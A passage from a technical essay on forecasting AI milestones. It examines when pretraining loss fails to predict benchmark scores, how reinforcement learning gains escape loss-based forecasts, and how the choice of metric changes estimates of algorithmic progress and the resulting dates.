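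Using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within three points. A standard S-curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. The forecast with hints covered a thousandfold increase in compute, a much larger range than in the test by Krajewski and colleagues.

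They also tried the first two kinds of hint on families of released models, using two benchmarks: mathematics competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Across all the families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints missed by three points.

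The comparison favours hints because its main results exclude cases where every model already scored above zero, which give a standard curve more usable data. On Delphi, the two kinds of written hint also produced long-range forecasts with large errors in opposite directions, so averaging the forecasts cancelled much of the error.

Random variation between training runs had a large effect on forecast error. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. With these averages, the logit-mixing forecasts missed by an average of 3.3 points across nine choices of which models to fit, compared with 10.2 points with only the original run at most budgets. Few outside forecasters can reduce their errors this way, because developers usually release one copy of each model.

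Hints also require correct worked solutions, and logit mixing requires a teacher that performs well on the task. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could see the answer as the teacher. For each released family, the teacher had to be a model from that family, and the forecasts were poor.

The teacher also creates a problem for forecasting high milestones. With enough help, every model approaches the teacher's accuracy, and the fit uses that level to estimate the upper limit A, which also caps the forecast without hints. If the teacher scores 90%, the law may give no date for a 95% milestone, even if larger models could reach it. The successful Delphi forecast was for a score of 25.9%, which is far too low to test the curve near its upper limit.

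## When loss and task performance part ways

A loss-based forecast shares Finnveden's assumption that two models with the same held-out loss do equally well on a task, and also assumes that lower loss brings a better score. Both assumptions hold often enough that loss has become the most widely used proxy metric. But they fail outright on some tasks, and they can also fail when developers change the training data, architecture or post-training.

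### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Gadre and colleagues used loss to predict the average error over a set of benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the same results on 46 individual tasks. They checked whether each task's score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. The scores on 18 tasks (39%) did, and the other 28 fell into five irregular patterns.

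| Pattern | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves along a straight line in the transformed loss |
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction |
| Noisy | Improves, but erratically |
| Trendless | Shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises along an S-curve |

The 39% is the share of tasks that one simple formula fits, so it understates what a careful forecaster could do. An S-curve is usable once some models are past the bend, and a larger test might reduce the noise in some scores. Inverse, nonmonotonic and trendless tasks are a worse problem because a link function in which scores always rise as loss falls will give a wrong date for them.

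A task's pattern can also change with the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared these results with those of a second project, which shared ten of the tasks. They measured the loss of 200 saved models from that project, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same web text. Three tasks clearly changed:

- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first project and followed a clean curve in the second. The projects had used different numbers of answer options.
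- MMLU scores improved in both projects, but the shape and noisiness of the trend differed greatly.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a visible trend only in the first project. The second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

They excluded another benchmark, SIQA, from the analysis because the first project's software had graded responses against wrong answers. A forecaster unaware of that error might have attributed the resulting curve to the language models themselves.

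### Which text to measure the loss on

Training losses are not comparable between models trained on different collections of text, so researchers measure every model's loss on the same validation text. The choice of validation text can determine which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, measuring the loss separately on web text and on code in 100 programming languages.

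| Benchmark | Loss measured on web text | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both collections give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns use the same benchmark scores and differ only in which loss is on the horizontal axis. The reversal probably occurs because a model trained on little code has a high loss on code however well it handles conversation, so its CoQA score looks high for its loss. A forecaster can therefore get two link functions, and two dates, from the same set of models, depending on which loss they use.

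### Scores that stay at chance until a loss threshold

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues measured link functions under unusually well-controlled conditions. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a saved copy of each model on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

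On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996 for both HellaSwag and the general-knowledge question set TriviaQA. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

The threshold was the same for all four tasks, despite their different languages and answer formats. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains why these four lag, since a reading test with almost the same format as MMLU improved from the start. However, the four tasks are weak evidence that all difficult tasks start improving at the same loss, because one is a translation of another and the remaining two are similar exams.

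Exact-match scoring can create jumps like these, so the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, but the threshold remained. One measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. It improved before the threshold but did not fall below 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. The early improvement therefore reflected better-calibrated guessing rather than knowledge of the answers, and a forecaster who extrapolated it would have mistaken it for progress on the exam.

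Wei and colleagues had defined emergence by model size. Du and colleagues define it by loss instead, writing the score above chance as

Q′ = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls. If η is known, a loss law turns it into an amount of compute and then a date. For a task on which every model still guesses, however, the scores indicate only that η is below the lowest loss so far.

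A second experiment in the same paper used 28 smaller models, trained from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks, so nobody could have worked out from their scores how far away the rise was. If compute grows fivefold a year, then under the refitted Chinchilla exponents a threshold at half of today's reducible loss is 2.4 years away and one at a quarter is 4.8 years away, but today's scores would be the same in either case.

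The value of 2.2 does not carry over to models with other training text or another tokenizer.

### Different training data at the same loss

Loss can be misleading even when it is measured on the task itself. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages and saved copies along the way. They then fine-tuned each copy to translate and measured its cross-entropy and BLEU score on the translation task. BLEU scores a translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

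When the pretraining text was half English and half French, cross-entropy and BLEU scores for English-to-French translation both improved steadily with more pretraining. With English text alone and a fairly small fine-tuning set of 42 or 210 million tokens, cross-entropy kept falling along a power law, but BLEU stopped following its own fitted curve and sometimes fell. Two other measures of translation quality behaved like BLEU. The same divergence appeared after pretraining only on German or only on Romanian, but not after pretraining only on French.

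Mismatched data does not always have this effect. English-to-German scores rose smoothly even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone. With 21 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, pretraining hardly mattered. Fine-tuning for a single task also differs from how people use general models today. Still, in the cases where translations got worse, a forecaster who tracked only cross-entropy would have recorded steady progress. Isik and colleagues also found that BLEU was generally low wherever their law for it failed to fit, so a poor fit suggests a problem with the data.

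The best defence of loss as a proxy comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in *LLMs on the Line*. They changed one ingredient of training at a time and compared more than 6,000 saved models. For each setup, they fitted a curve from the loss on general text, L_x, to the loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions, L_y:

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, but changing the model's size, tokenizer, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, a different architecture, also had little or no effect. The table shows four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens.

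| Model | Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Average loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, assigns about 22 times as much probability to the tokens of the correct MMLU answers. The difference is largest on MMLU, but the average over five benchmarks is in the same direction. Switching between Llama and Mamba while keeping the data fixed changes the MMLU figure by 0.1 to 0.3.

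Even with these results, forecasting accuracy still requires a way to convert loss into accuracy. *LLMs on the Line* measures the loss on correct answers, and its curve fits ARC-Challenge just as well for a Mamba model that never scored above chance on that test. Converting answer loss into accuracy reintroduces the prediction errors of two-stage fits.

Small shifts in the link between loss and task score can greatly change a milestone's forecast date. Suppose that a milestone needs a loss of 1.87 with today's data, and that better data would give the same score at a loss of 1.90. If the loss law stays the same, the refitted Chinchilla constants imply that this cuts the compute required by a factor of 14. If compute grows fivefold a year, the milestone arrives 1.6 years sooner, with no unusual change in the loss trend beforehand.

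### Different networks at the same loss

Models trained on the same data can have equal loss but different ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196 for one artificial grammar). They trained models to fill in hidden words, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify grammatical categories from the models' internal representations.

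| Source of the representations | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained networks have the same architecture and 235 million parameters. The adversarial version had an extra training objective designed to spoil the representations without raising the loss. The true probabilities have a perfect loss but the worst scores, because correct probabilities need not contain the grammatical features in a form that a simple classifier can use.

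Ordinary choices about model size and training length had effects similar to those of adversarially training a model to be less useful, which nobody does with commercial models. On three kinds of artificial text, larger models scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points higher than smaller ones at almost the same loss. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to *flatness*, meaning that small changes to a model's parameters barely affect its loss. They proved, under certain assumptions, that once a model has reached the minimum loss, the randomness in standard training pushes it towards greater flatness. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the tasks.

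The effect was clearest very close to the minimum loss, and Du and colleagues object that large language models are far from theirs. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2024. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model with Grok 4's compute budget would be only 0.047 nats above the minimum, compared with 0.008 nats for Liu and colleagues' ordinary model. However, the minimum loss for real text is very uncertain, and training a classifier on a model's internal representations is a different test from asking the model a question in a prompt.

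More direct evidence comes from *mixture-of-experts* models, the design behind many of today's leading systems. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. Every model in the main comparison was trained on the same 125 billion tokens.

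Adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as it fell. GSM8K scores improved up to a point and then got worse, although the loss was still falling. Two programming tests showed the same reversal. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at reasoning.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. Reasoning benefits from more computation per token, which extra inactive experts do not provide. It also needs enough training data for each parameter, and reasoning scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting both active and inactive parameters. Recalling facts mainly requires storage, so adding parameters kept improving recall. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) had also found that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning.

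The pattern held after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and when the final answer was chosen by a vote over 128 answers to each question. With more training text, though, a developer might be able to add more experts before reasoning got worse, so these results don't imply that any particular commercial model has too many.

These findings conflict with *LLMs on the Line*, which concludes that architecture hardly matters and that other designs are unlikely to change this. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement. That study tested common sense and factual knowledge, and Nakamura and colleagues also found that loss predicts scores well on such tasks, but that the number of experts and the learning rate mattered for reasoning. The evidence that loss predicts scores is weakest for reasoning, which forecasters tend to care about most.

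### Gains that come after pretraining

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, but it begins after the pretraining loss is final. A link function that predicts task scores from that loss therefore can't account for any improvement from reinforcement learning.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law that applies to this stage. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They tracked the pass rate over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, and fitted

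R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. This S-curve was chosen because it gave more stable fits than a power law.

The curve fitted to a run's first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

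The ceiling depends on details of the training method. Computing the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Solving the equation for compute shows what this means for a milestone:

C = C_mid·((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B)

Suppose the model starts at a pass rate of 20% and B is 1. With a ceiling of 61%, reaching 55% takes 5.8 times C_mid, and reaching 60% takes 40 times C_mid. With a ceiling of 52%, the model never reaches either. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, with the same loss, but differ in numerical precision.

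*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a law that has no ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b a fitted slope. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. In mathematics, their extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute. They were less steady for coding and planning. A doubling takes only five months if compute grows fivefold a year, and Khatri and colleagues cite more than a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3. A forecast years ahead would go far beyond the tested range, and the two laws would disagree about whether the milestone ever arrives.

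Total training compute can also fail to reflect these gains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. On a graph of scores against total compute, it would appear almost directly above its base model.

Longer reasoning at answer time does not change the model's parameters, so it cannot change the loss. The same is true of voting, which samples many answers and picks the most common. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 20%. The most common answer among 128 attempts will almost always be right. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting lowers the score instead. In both cases, a link function fitted to single attempts will predict the wrong score for voting.

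Pretraining loss is still informative if the amount of reinforcement learning is known. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on chess and then trained them with reinforcement learning, in a setting where they could control the whole process. At a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics. A forecast for such models therefore needs both the pretraining loss and the amount of reinforcement-learning compute.

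Using accuracy measured partway through training instead of loss to forecast final performance is also unreliable. Developers often train a model on worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that more passes over the same examples could raise scores before reinforcement learning but lower them afterward. For Qwen3 models, adding examples substantially improved scores before reinforcement learning but left final scores unchanged.

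### One laboratory or the whole industry

A laboratory planning a family of models can keep its data, tokenizer and training method the same from small models to large ones. *LLMs on the Line* found that loss predicts task performance under these conditions. The laboratory also knows when it departs from them, and can then train a few small models to measure how that relationship has changed.

A laboratory choosing between designs may not even need the link function. Lourie and Cho called downstream scaling laws unreliable in 2025, but their 2026 work on small models relies on the correspondence between loss and capability. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities when the pretraining data is fixed, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. The two positions are compatible because the laboratory needs to know only which design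 will have the lower loss, while someone dating a milestone needs to know what score that loss will bring.

A forecaster who compares companies has none of these advantages, because the models differ in their data, experts and later training all at once. Patel and colleagues tested 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and found that task-specific proxies ranked them much better than loss did. The rank correlation between loss on web text and benchmark scores was only 0.25 on GPQA's science questions and on two competitions, one in mathematics and one in programming, and the highest for any benchmark was 0.54. Part of the problem may be that later training changes how a model predicts ordinary web text, which would distort the loss itself.

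Even a single company's training data changes from one model generation to the next, so the points on its loss trend may not share one link function. If a company moved its training mix towards mathematics and code, for example, its models could become better at reasoning while their loss on general web text barely improved.

### Checks before trusting a loss-based date

The easiest check is to plot the task score against the loss, with one point per model, before fitting anything. Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend such plots together with regression diagnostics. For a forecast, the most important part of the plot is the end with the lowest losses. If the models at that end all lie on one side of the fitted curve, extending the curve will probably increase the error. The losses must also span a wide enough range to show a trend.

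If every model still scores at chance, forecasters cannot predict a date from the loss trend. They can report that no model has crossed the threshold, or use hinted benchmarks and expert solutions, which yield data from weaker models.

It takes little work to remeasure the loss of any model with public weights on a second text, such as code instead of web pages. If the forecast date then moves by years, it depends on the choice of text, which has nothing to do with the milestone.

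A forecaster can check whether one link function fits all the models by labeling each point with its developer, training data and number of active parameters. If model families form separate curves, the forecaster should fit them separately and state whose next model the date refers to.

For a reasoning milestone, the scores should come from models with similar amounts of reinforcement learning and similar limits on answer length, or the forecast should include both as inputs. A base model's pass-at-k is a quick way to judge how it will respond to reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints of a model and found that those with a higher pass-at-k beforehand generally had a higher one afterwards.

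The most demanding check is a backtest across model generations or companies. The forecaster should fit the link between loss and task performance to one generation of models, or one company's, and use it to date a score that a later generation or a rival has already reached. If that date is wrong by two years, the next forecast needs an interval at least that wide. A backtest within one family is less demanding because it tests the shape of the curve but holds fixed the things most likely to differ in a public forecast.

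## How the metric sets the assumed rate of algorithmic progress

A link function that passes all these checks still gives only an amount of compute. Converting that amount into a year requires g, the yearly growth of effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms and data. Researchers can't observe that gain directly, so they infer it from released models by estimating how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one's performance. They can compare performance by loss or by benchmark score, so the choice of metric affects both the fitted curve and the growth rate used in a forecast.

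### An estimate from perplexity

The best-known loss-based estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. For about 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023, they also knew the size, the amount of training data and the publication date. They then added time to the Chinchilla law:

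L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b measure how fast each term shrinks when N and D stay the same, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. Effective parameters double every (α/a)·ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/b)·ln 2 years. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

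The preferred version of the equation gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed loss to halve. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation, and some that let the scaling exponents change over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one. Most versions set E, the floor under the loss, to zero because the data could not determine it. This hardly affected the doubling time, although the floor can move a loss milestone by years.

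The estimate excludes post-training. It counts better data only if that data helps a model predict Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank text. Switching from C4 to educational web pages greatly improved predictions of exam answers but left loss on general text unchanged, so the switch could count as no progress.

The equation also treats all developers as having the same algorithms in any given year. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those algorithms to compute. The opposite pattern biases the result in the other direction. Parker Whitfill argued that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Epoch AI's review of software progress, whose author worked on the estimate, calls this argument potentially a devastating rebuttal.

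### An estimate from benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with a capability score. It uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate the score from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using compute or release date. The best models' scores rose 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six a year, roughly twice the factor estimated from loss.

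*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that estimates like these are residuals, meaning that they attribute to software any growth in capability that compute does not explain. They therefore depend on how much capability a given increase in compute is assumed to add. Suppose, for illustration, that compute grows fivefold a year and that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.37 units of capability. A yearly rise of 0.55 units then implies that effective compute grows 30-fold, with software contributing a factor of six. Software's factor would be only 2.5 if a tenfold increase added 0.5 units, and almost 14 if it added 0.3.

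Benchmark scores of finished models reflect gains from post-training, which loss does not measure. But according to Epoch AI, no existing estimate fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute it uses. Developers can also raise benchmark scores by training for the benchmarks. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, and lower on GeoBench, a test that involves images, than their overall capability predicted, which is weak evidence that developers specialise. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks targeted training makes the fast estimates only slightly less credible, because models generalise to some extent.

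The two metrics may differ most in how they treat data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text does not fairly compare models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute requirement by a factor of 12 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. A metric that misses improvements in data would miss most of that progress.

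Their experiment also shows that benchmarks can give a slower rate than the estimate from perplexity. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out post-training and private data, and Patel and Han expect curation to matter less for large models. The rate therefore depends on the period, the scale and the choice of models as well as the metric.

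Other estimates also differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving with a 2025 guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate based on falling prices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models that were most efficient for their time. It found progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of points, and that error bars across the literature range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its reviewer's best guess for all training is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

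### A thousandfold gain at each rate

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and physical compute stays fixed, so software has to supply the whole gain. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the almost ten doublings required take 6.6 years. If it grows sixfold a year, the same gain takes log(1000)/log(6), or 3.9 years.

| Basis of the efficiency rate | Gain per year | Wait with compute fixed | Wait with compute growing fivefold a year |
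|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | 2.8× | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Equal loss, slow end of the interval | 1.8× | 11.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Equal loss, fast end of the interval | 5.3× | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Equal capability score | 6× | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI reviewer's best guess | 10× | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

Estimating algorithmic progress from benchmarks instead of loss brings the milestone forward by 2.8 years if compute is fixed. If compute grows fivefold a year, the difference is only seven months, because growth in physical compute accounts for much of the progress toward the milestone under either metric. The choice of efficiency estimate therefore matters most when compute growth slows, which is also when past rates of algorithmic progress are least likely to hold.

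### Gains that depend on scale

At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for that gain experimentally. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for other innovations added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

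Their proposed explanation is that some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scales. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute. In Epoch AI's summary of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Between those two points, the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. If that continued while compute grew fivefold a year, the measured advantage would almost double every year, even without new innovations.

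The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues considered give a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers shows rapid algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM, but none when compared with an earlier transformer of the same design.

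The extrapolation is long because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP (10¹⁷ for LSTMs) and the 2023 budgets were near 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than scale does.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, both waits in the fixed-compute example are too short, because the rates come from years when compute was growing fast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 3×10²⁵. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To measure the gain at constant compute, the company would use the new algorithms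 to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5×10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and a thousandfold improvement takes 7.5 years instead of 5.7. Davidson expects the real correction to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, since compute grows little between measurements, but only the companies have the data to check this.

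### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

Every estimate so far requires knowing the training compute of the models it covers, which outsiders have mostly had to guess for recent models. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025, is at least five times that.

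Anthropic said that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some used far less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶, because Anthropic said only "most". McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a fit that assumes all developers use the same algorithms is wrong in the way that Whitfill described.

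The companies' own figures can give very different rates of progress depending on which of the two metrics is used. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the three had used equal compute, a loss-based estimate would show no software progress over those eight months, because the improvement came after pretraining.

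In 2026 the disagreement reversed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, 机器之心 reports. A loss trend cannot separate the effects of bigger training runs from those of better software, and any efficiency rate derived from this one would also depend heavily on which years the forecaster included.

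*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If software is the cause, rates of algorithmic progress measured up to 2023 or 2025 are probably too low for a forecast made now.

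### Forecasts built on public compute estimates

If outside estimates of compute were too high by the same factor for every model, a forecast would hardly change, because only ratios of compute matter. An overestimate that grows over time is more serious, because it makes physical compute appear to grow faster than it did and software progress, which is the residual, appear slower than it was.

Suppose performance implies that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Public estimates put growth in physical compute at fivefold, which leaves threefold for software. Suppose the true rates are the reverse, with threefold growth in physical compute and fivefold in software. While both trends continue, the error doesn't change the forecast, because a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 2.6 years either way. But if physical compute stops growing, the forecaster will expect the same gain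 to take 6.3 years when it will actually take 4.3. A forecaster who corrects the software rate to fivefold but keeps the public estimate for physical compute will instead expect 25-fold growth while both trends continue, and so a wait of 2.1 years rather than 2.6.

Overestimating the compute of recent models also distorts a direct fit from compute to benchmark scores. It places those models too far to the right on the graph, which flattens the curve and raises the compute that a milestone seems to require. Overestimating the growth in compute offsets part of this error, but only if the forecaster takes the growth rate and the models' compute from the same set of estimates.

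机器之心 reports that Kaplan also suggested a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, a forecast that tracks only the size of the largest run would give no date for any milestone expected to require a larger one, however fast models improved. Developers would still need compute, which Kaplan considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data, which estimates for individual models do not count.
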